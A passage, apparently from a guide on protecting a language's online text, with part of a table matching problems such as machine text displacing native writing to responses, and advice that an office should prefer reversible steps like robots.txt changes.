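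| A poor translation system about to launch | A speakers' trial, with translation out of the language released first | Other companies' systems |
| Machine text rising while native writing falls | Paid writing and a filter together | The yearly cost |

When the findings don't clearly match one row, the office should begin with steps it can reverse. It can remove a flag from a document or change a robots.txt file in a minute. Deleted pages may be impossible to recover, and withdrawing a translation system does not remove the text people have already published with it.
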